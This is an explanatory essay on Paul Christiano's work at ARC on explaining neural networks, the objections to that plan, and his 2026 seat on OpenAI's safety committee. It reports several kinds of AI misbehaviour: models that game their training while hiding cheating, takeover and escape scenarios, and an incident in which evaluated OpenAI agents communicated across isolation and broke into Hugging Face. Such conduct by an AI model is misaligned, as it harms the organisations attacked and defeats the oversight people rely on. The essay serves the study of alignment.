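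The other bet is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon. Mathematicians discover surprising patterns by hand and have been able to explain them by hand. Gradient descent finds far more complicated patterns when it trains a neural network, and Christiano hopes it can find the explanations too. He gave this bet less than even odds.

ARC's own work provides evidence mostly about the second bet, and it isn't encouraging yet. A computer can easily train a 432-parameter model to find the second-largest of ten numbers, but several researchers have failed to explain the resulting model. They were working largely by hand, though, and the bet is about an automated search that ARC hasn't built.

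### Matolcsi's objections and Christiano's answers

The most detailed criticism comes from David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had stopped believing in the plan. He published his objections in 2025 with ARC's support. He thought the research might well produce useful techniques, but he put the full plan's chance of working at about zero, while his former colleagues usually said 10 to 20 percent. He admitted that his number might sound overconfident, and that he had never fully understood how Christiano and Xu saw the plan.

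Matolcsi doubted the first bet even within mathematics. The Hadamard conjecture says that for every size divisible by four, there is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but ARC's researchers couldn't find a simple argument for it. They therefore had to believe either that it is false or that it has a simple explanation everyone has missed. Matolcsi found this an awkward foundation for a plan to align AI.

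Matolcsi worried most about facts that have no explanation inside the network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words appear together in its training data. The full reason lies in American history, so an explanation of the model has to include the pairing as a brute fact. But if it may also include as a brute fact that the model behaves well whenever people ask it to, it can't show whether the model is deceiving them. Matolcsi didn't see how to decide which facts an explanation could leave unexplained. He also feared that a search for explanations would waste effort. A model may encode the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without encoding a theory of gravity, and a search that rewards deep explanations might be spent on rediscovering Newton's theory before any of it went to finding deception.

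One ARC researcher first replied that a theory of heuristic arguments for neural networks would be valuable even without an answer to this, but then conceded that no realistic use of the theory could avoid the question. Christiano gave a fuller answer in 2026, writing that ARC no longer treats any fact about a pure calculation as brute. The estimator should be able to work out, for instance, how much losing a queen hurts a chess program's chances against a given opponent. Only facts about the outside world count as brute, and ARC wants those to be as simple as possible. "Obama follows Barack" is simple enough, but "this model always behaves well when asked" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for simple facts wouldn't settle on it. He also thought ARC no longer had to decide which parts of a model deserve an explanation, because a single explanation should cover everything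 the model has learned, and the estimator can handle unimportant details by running for longer.

This position is clearer than the one Matolcsi criticised, and it means ARC can't dismiss a failure on a purely computational task by calling the behaviour a brute fact. It is also much more demanding, because for a model with a trillion parameters, ARC now hopes for one explanation of about the same size that helps answer almost any question about the model. Christiano acknowledged that the changes make the plan look a lot more ambitious and move the difficulty to its earlier steps.

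Christiano agreed with another objection. Matolcsi had pointed out that an AI might do its job by designing a second AI, and that an explanation could then rest on the second AI competently pursuing its goal, without showing whether it does so honestly. Christiano replied that ARC offers no guarantee about systems that other AI systems build, and that it would help an automated researcher as it would a human one, by providing good alignment methods.

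Matolcsi also raised the practical problem that if a company keeps adapting a model it trained years ago, ARC's program can't have monitored the original training. He believed ARC accepted that this could be fatal to the plan unless the company was willing to train a new model from scratch.

He said he would be extremely impressed if ARC found one method that explained several small networks doing different algorithmic tasks, and would then have some hope that it could work on realistic models.

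## Christiano's return to ARC and appointment to OpenAI's board in 2026

While David Matolcsi and his former colleagues were arguing over ARC's plan in 2025, Christiano was working for the US government. The Commerce Department had made him head of AI safety at its AI Safety Institute in April 2024. SiliconANGLE (2024) singled him out among the institute's new leaders as the one who had been called a former "AI doomer". The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Christiano says on his website he was technical lead at both. According to the OpenAI Foundation, his government work spanned two administrations and included evaluating frontier models for abilities that matter to national security.

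ARC continued to operate while Christiano was away. Jacob Hilton, the former OpenAI researcher who had counted the departures from the Reflection team, worked there during those years and stayed as vice president of research when Christiano returned.

Christiano announced his return as ARC's executive director in August 2026. In the announcement, he mentioned an attack that OpenAI had disclosed a few weeks earlier, in which its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. He planned to spend most of the next six months on ARC's research. He would keep advising governments and AI developers, including one day a week at CAISI, and might do more advising later.

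### Theory as a backup plan

Christiano argued that developers might be training AI systems to hide their misbehaviour. When a model cheats at a task, developers can train it in environments that penalise cheating. The model may then learn to stop, or it may learn to keep pursuing reward while trying harder not to get caught. He thought evidence from the last few years had made the second outcome look more likely.

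A powerful model of the second kind might escape human control so that it could cheat without being penalized. If its developers regained control and retrained it, the next version would have a reason to stop them from noticing. A model with ambitious long-term goals would be even more dangerous but might look safer, because it would pass every test to get deployed as widely as possible. Christiano didn't know whether larger training runs would produce either kind of model, but he thought developers had only crude tools for preventing it.

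In Christiano's view, most current alignment research tries to shape how models generalise from their training, block malicious behaviour, or detect misalignment. He called it great work but could see how all of it might fail together. Models might settle into gaming their training and find ways of taking over that people can't block. Developers might also be unable to tell whether a threat reported by an AI assistant is real. He wrote that, if he had to guess, there was a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI break down before it becomes broadly superhuman.

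In that case, the field would need another approach, and the existing work would have given it some time to find one. Christiano expected that time to be months or years rather than decades. He thought people would spend much of it on emergencies, and that AI systems might help less than hoped because their strategic and conceptual work could still be "slop" that only looks good in the short term. He therefore wanted some people to start on the alternative right away.

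Christiano no longer expected to learn much from waiting to see how existing methods fail, although a failure might suggest a fix. A model that hacks a company to get reward and one that tries to take over a government are doing similar things at different levels of ability, so nothing conceptually new has to happen in between. He also reread an essay on prosaic AI that he had written in 2016 and found it a good description of the AI of 2026. If he could describe these systems ten years in advance, researchers can probably prepare for their successors too.

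Christiano's case for theory was now more modest than in 2021, when he hoped that laboratories would adopt ARC's ideas right away. He called ARC's approach the most promising single backup plan if ordinary methods fail. He also wrote that most alignment work should go into building a scientific understanding of AI systems, with a bit of effort left for fundamentally new methods. He thought he had underrated that scientific understanding in 2016.

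### The new odds and the old ones

Christiano gave ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. To succeed, ARC would need an efficient, automatic way of finding explanations for trained models. The method would have to work on models trained on real-world data and answer questions about their behaviour that nobody can answer by running the models many times.

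He expected success to greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. But he estimated that ARC's work over the next few years would lower that risk by only a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20 percent to 19.6 percent. Even a successful ARC would leave some of the risk, and someone else might have found the same methods without it. He still thought very few other options could compete with ARC's work. He argued that if every safety project with similar resources were as promising, some would succeed.

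Christiano's 2026 estimate is much lower than the 25 to 50 percent chance he gave in 2021 of finding a good alignment method, but the two estimates are for different goals. The earlier one was for finding an algorithm for which nobody could describe a plausible way it could fail. He set no deadline for it, and he thought then that transformative AI was probably decades away. The 2026 estimate is for ARC finishing methods that work on real models before superhuman AI arrives.

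If Christiano still thought there was an even chance that a good method exists on paper, and a one-in-five chance that ARC could make such a method work in time, the combined chance would be 10 percent. So he could have arrived at the lower number without changing his mind about theory. But he never broke the 10 percent down this way, so he may have changed his mind.

ARC can also now find out if its approach is wrong. In 2021, Christiano could keep proposing methods and breaking them for as long as he had ideas. By 2026, ARC was betting on a specific technical claim about explaining neural networks. He wrote that if the bet fails, there is a significant probability that ARC will discover this within 6 to 12 months, or by about August 2027. He didn't say how large that probability was or which result would persuade him to stop.

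### Whether current methods already fail

One reader thought Christiano's announcement contradicted itself. Christiano had written that modern AI systems aren't aligned with what people intend, and the reader asked how he could then give existing methods a 70 to 80 percent chance of lasting until superhuman AI if they didn't work on the systems of the time.

Christiano replied that he had meant "break down" more narrowly. In his sense, a method breaks down when developers can't use it to get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over. A model that cheats on its tasks is misaligned, but developers can still get a lot of work out of it and stay in charge.

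On this definition, his 70 to 80 percent is much less optimistic than it sounds, because he thought it fairly likely that existing methods could work in principle and that an AI takeover would happen anyway because developers applied them badly. He regarded this as one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC, since in that case a new theory would help less than getting companies to be careful.

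The reader also criticised those existing methods, arguing that most of what people call alignment research consists of building more training environments vaguely associated with good behaviour. As far as the reader could tell, recent break-ins by AI agents had occurred at roughly similar rates across companies that had invested very differently in alignment. And companies supervised their agents so poorly that they sometimes took weeks to notice a break-in.

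Christiano said he did count adjusting the training environments as an existing method, along with training models on documents that describe how they should behave and having one model monitor another's traffic. He thought these methods were more likely to help than the reader did, but didn't think the disagreement was worth pursuing there. The reader conceded that they might conceivably scale to superintelligence, but called the case for it very weak. Neither offered a way to test the 20 to 30 percent figure.

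### The seat on the OpenAI Foundation's board

On 9 September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano to its board and the board's Safety and Security Committee. The Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI Group PBC, the company that builds and sells OpenAI's models. According to the Foundation's announcement, Christiano is a director only of the nonprofit and attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported instead that he was joining both boards.

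His committee has considerable formal power. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed to conditions set by the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee oversees safety and security in model development and deployment. It can require safeguards and can halt a release even when the model falls within OpenAI's own risk limits. The company also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. On such matters, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

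The appointment also helped OpenAI meet a deadline. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says that, within a year of the restructuring, the nonprofit must have at least two directors who sit only on its board. The two boards had almost the same members, including Sam Altman, and only the committee's chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, sat on the nonprofit's board alone. Christiano became the second such director about seven weeks before the deadline. OpenAI needed to name somebody that autumn, though it could easily have picked someone less outspoken.

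It is harder to tell how the committee uses its power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that considers the restructuring a major loss for the public, reviewed the evidence shortly before Christiano's appointment and found some of it encouraging. At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more information had held up others, and that nobody had pushed back. But the group found no public sign that the committee had any staff of its own, and the committee's members work part-time.

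By the group's account, roughly 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. The company took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack. The group could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

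All this happened while OpenAI was testing unreleased models, so the power to halt a release would not have prevented it. The committee's approval right might have, if it covers how the company trains and tests models internally. OpenAI hasn't published the contract or explained what it counts as a safety and security decision.

Christiano kept his government job as a senior technical adviser, but the Foundation said that in that role he would recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The second recusal is a large concession because evaluating models was a big part of what he had done in government. *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), a TechCrunch report reposted by Ammon News, doubted that the recusals would do much to calm concerns about the industry's influence on policy.

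Christiano also kept his job at ARC, which still listed him after the appointment as executive director, president, board member and one of five full-time researchers. Buck Shlegeris, his co-author on the 2018 paper about iterated amplification, is one of ARC's two other board members.

### Christiano's statement

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was now a meaningful risk of people permanently losing control of AI "in the very near term". He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He was joining because he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it rose to the occasion. He added that this was "not an endorsement or criticism" of OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and that outsiders should judge every AI developer by behaviour and results they can verify.

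The first of his two reasons for alarm was that AI might soon take over AI research. OpenAI had predicted that it might be able to fully automate this research within 18 months, while Christiano thought it could take anywhere from several months to several years. Automated researchers would then build better ones, which would build better ones still. If this feedback were strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the field had made in nearly a decade. He believed the result would be superintelligent AI.

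The second was the problem he had described in August, that developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can. Researchers had long thought this might lead agents to undermine human control and hide what they had done, and he considered recent incidents public evidence that the danger was more than theoretical. If developers build superintelligence without better alignment, he expected people to permanently lose control of it, in which case "most people could die".

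In a footnote, he put the risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. He therefore expected the danger to grow, since these numbers imply a risk of roughly 6 percent a year in the second and third years if the first passes safely. In August he had said that his overall probability of an AI takeover was similar to the 20 to 30 percent he gave for existing methods breaking down. If he meant much the same thing by loss of control as by takeover, he now thought at least half of the total risk would fall within three years. He warned that the numbers are his beliefs and don't come from a model.

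Christiano thought governments would have to coordinate, at home and internationally, to make the risk acceptable. But he also thought a single company could do a lot by slowing down when necessary, publishing evidence about the dangers and how well its safeguards work, and helping write shared standards.

### Reactions

Several news outlets focused on how odd it was for a company to appoint someone so worried about its product. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report, put Christiano's warning about mass death in its headline. The French technology press disagreed about what the appointment meant. Rahmoune (2026), in *OpenAI : un chercheur catastrophiste sur l'avenir de l'IA rejoint le conseil d'administration*, saw it as proof that OpenAI was starting to take safety seriously, while Begeek's *Paul Christiano rejoint OpenAI en pleine crise sur la sécurité*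 (2026) called it a very political signal and not a reassuring one.

Less than three weeks later, on 28 September, OpenAI said it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra because of its researchers' security concerns, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The company's head of safety systems said the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorised behaviour. The delay is little evidence of Christiano's influence, though it is what one would hope to see from a company with a strong safety committee. OpenAI credited its researchers, and an Astra model had gone on sale just before he joined.

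AI safety researchers argued about the appointment in the comments on *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, the copy of Christiano's statement on the forum LessWrong. One critic, who had also worked with OpenAI, gave up membership of Constellation, an AI safety organisation where Christiano's views are influential. The critic wrote that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the critic, to behave with little integrity. The critic thought that the main lesson of the past decade was how thoroughly AI companies had captured the safety field, and that Christiano's new position committed him to not discussing this honestly.

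Another commenter was comfortable with a division of labour in which some people give up speaking freely to influence governments and companies from inside, while others stay independent and speak out. On this view, Christiano had chosen influence over speaking freely years earlier, when he joined the government. Someone else thought it was crazy that people have to choose, and missed being able to look up what Christiano thought of each new idea.

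Readers also disagreed about his tone. Some thought he had softened the statement because he was now a director, which one of them found funny when newspapers were putting rogue AI systems on their front pages. Another thought the statement was stark compared with his earlier writing. Both readings could be right if he had become much more worried and was holding back some of that worry.

### The exit agreement and his reasons for leaving in 2021

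One commenter asked Christiano whether he had signed a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI. He confirmed publicly for the first time that he had signed the company's standard exit agreement. Another reader had cited a summary of what the agreement meant legally and in practice, and Christiano disagreed with it. He also said he held no OpenAI equity when he joined the government and held none in 2026.

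This confirms what *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* raised only as a suspicion in 2024. The absence of complaints in his 2021 account is therefore weak evidence that he had none. His 2022 comment is a better guide to his reasons for leaving. In it, he criticised OpenAI for speeding up AI but denied that this was directly why he left. One person in the thread took his long silence about the agreement as a sign that he might not speak up as a director either. The commenter who had first defended his decision to join the board found his explanation reasonable.

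Christiano's return to ARC supports the main reason he gave for leaving OpenAI in 2021, that he wanted to do theory. By 2026 he could choose among many jobs in AI safety, and he wrote that he was passing up a lot of them to lead a small organisation with a one-in-ten chance of reaching its main goals. He would have had little reason to make that choice if theory had only been a polite excuse for leaving.

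His return to OpenAI is more ambiguous, because he could have taken the board seat whether he had left on good terms or with serious doubts about how the company was run. He wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the board and the company's leaders took the risks, and Altman is one of those leaders. Dario Amodei, who left believing that Altman had lied to him, would be unlikely to write that. But new directors are usually polite about their colleagues, and Christiano joined a body that exists to restrain the company, when he thought the danger was far closer than he had in 2021.
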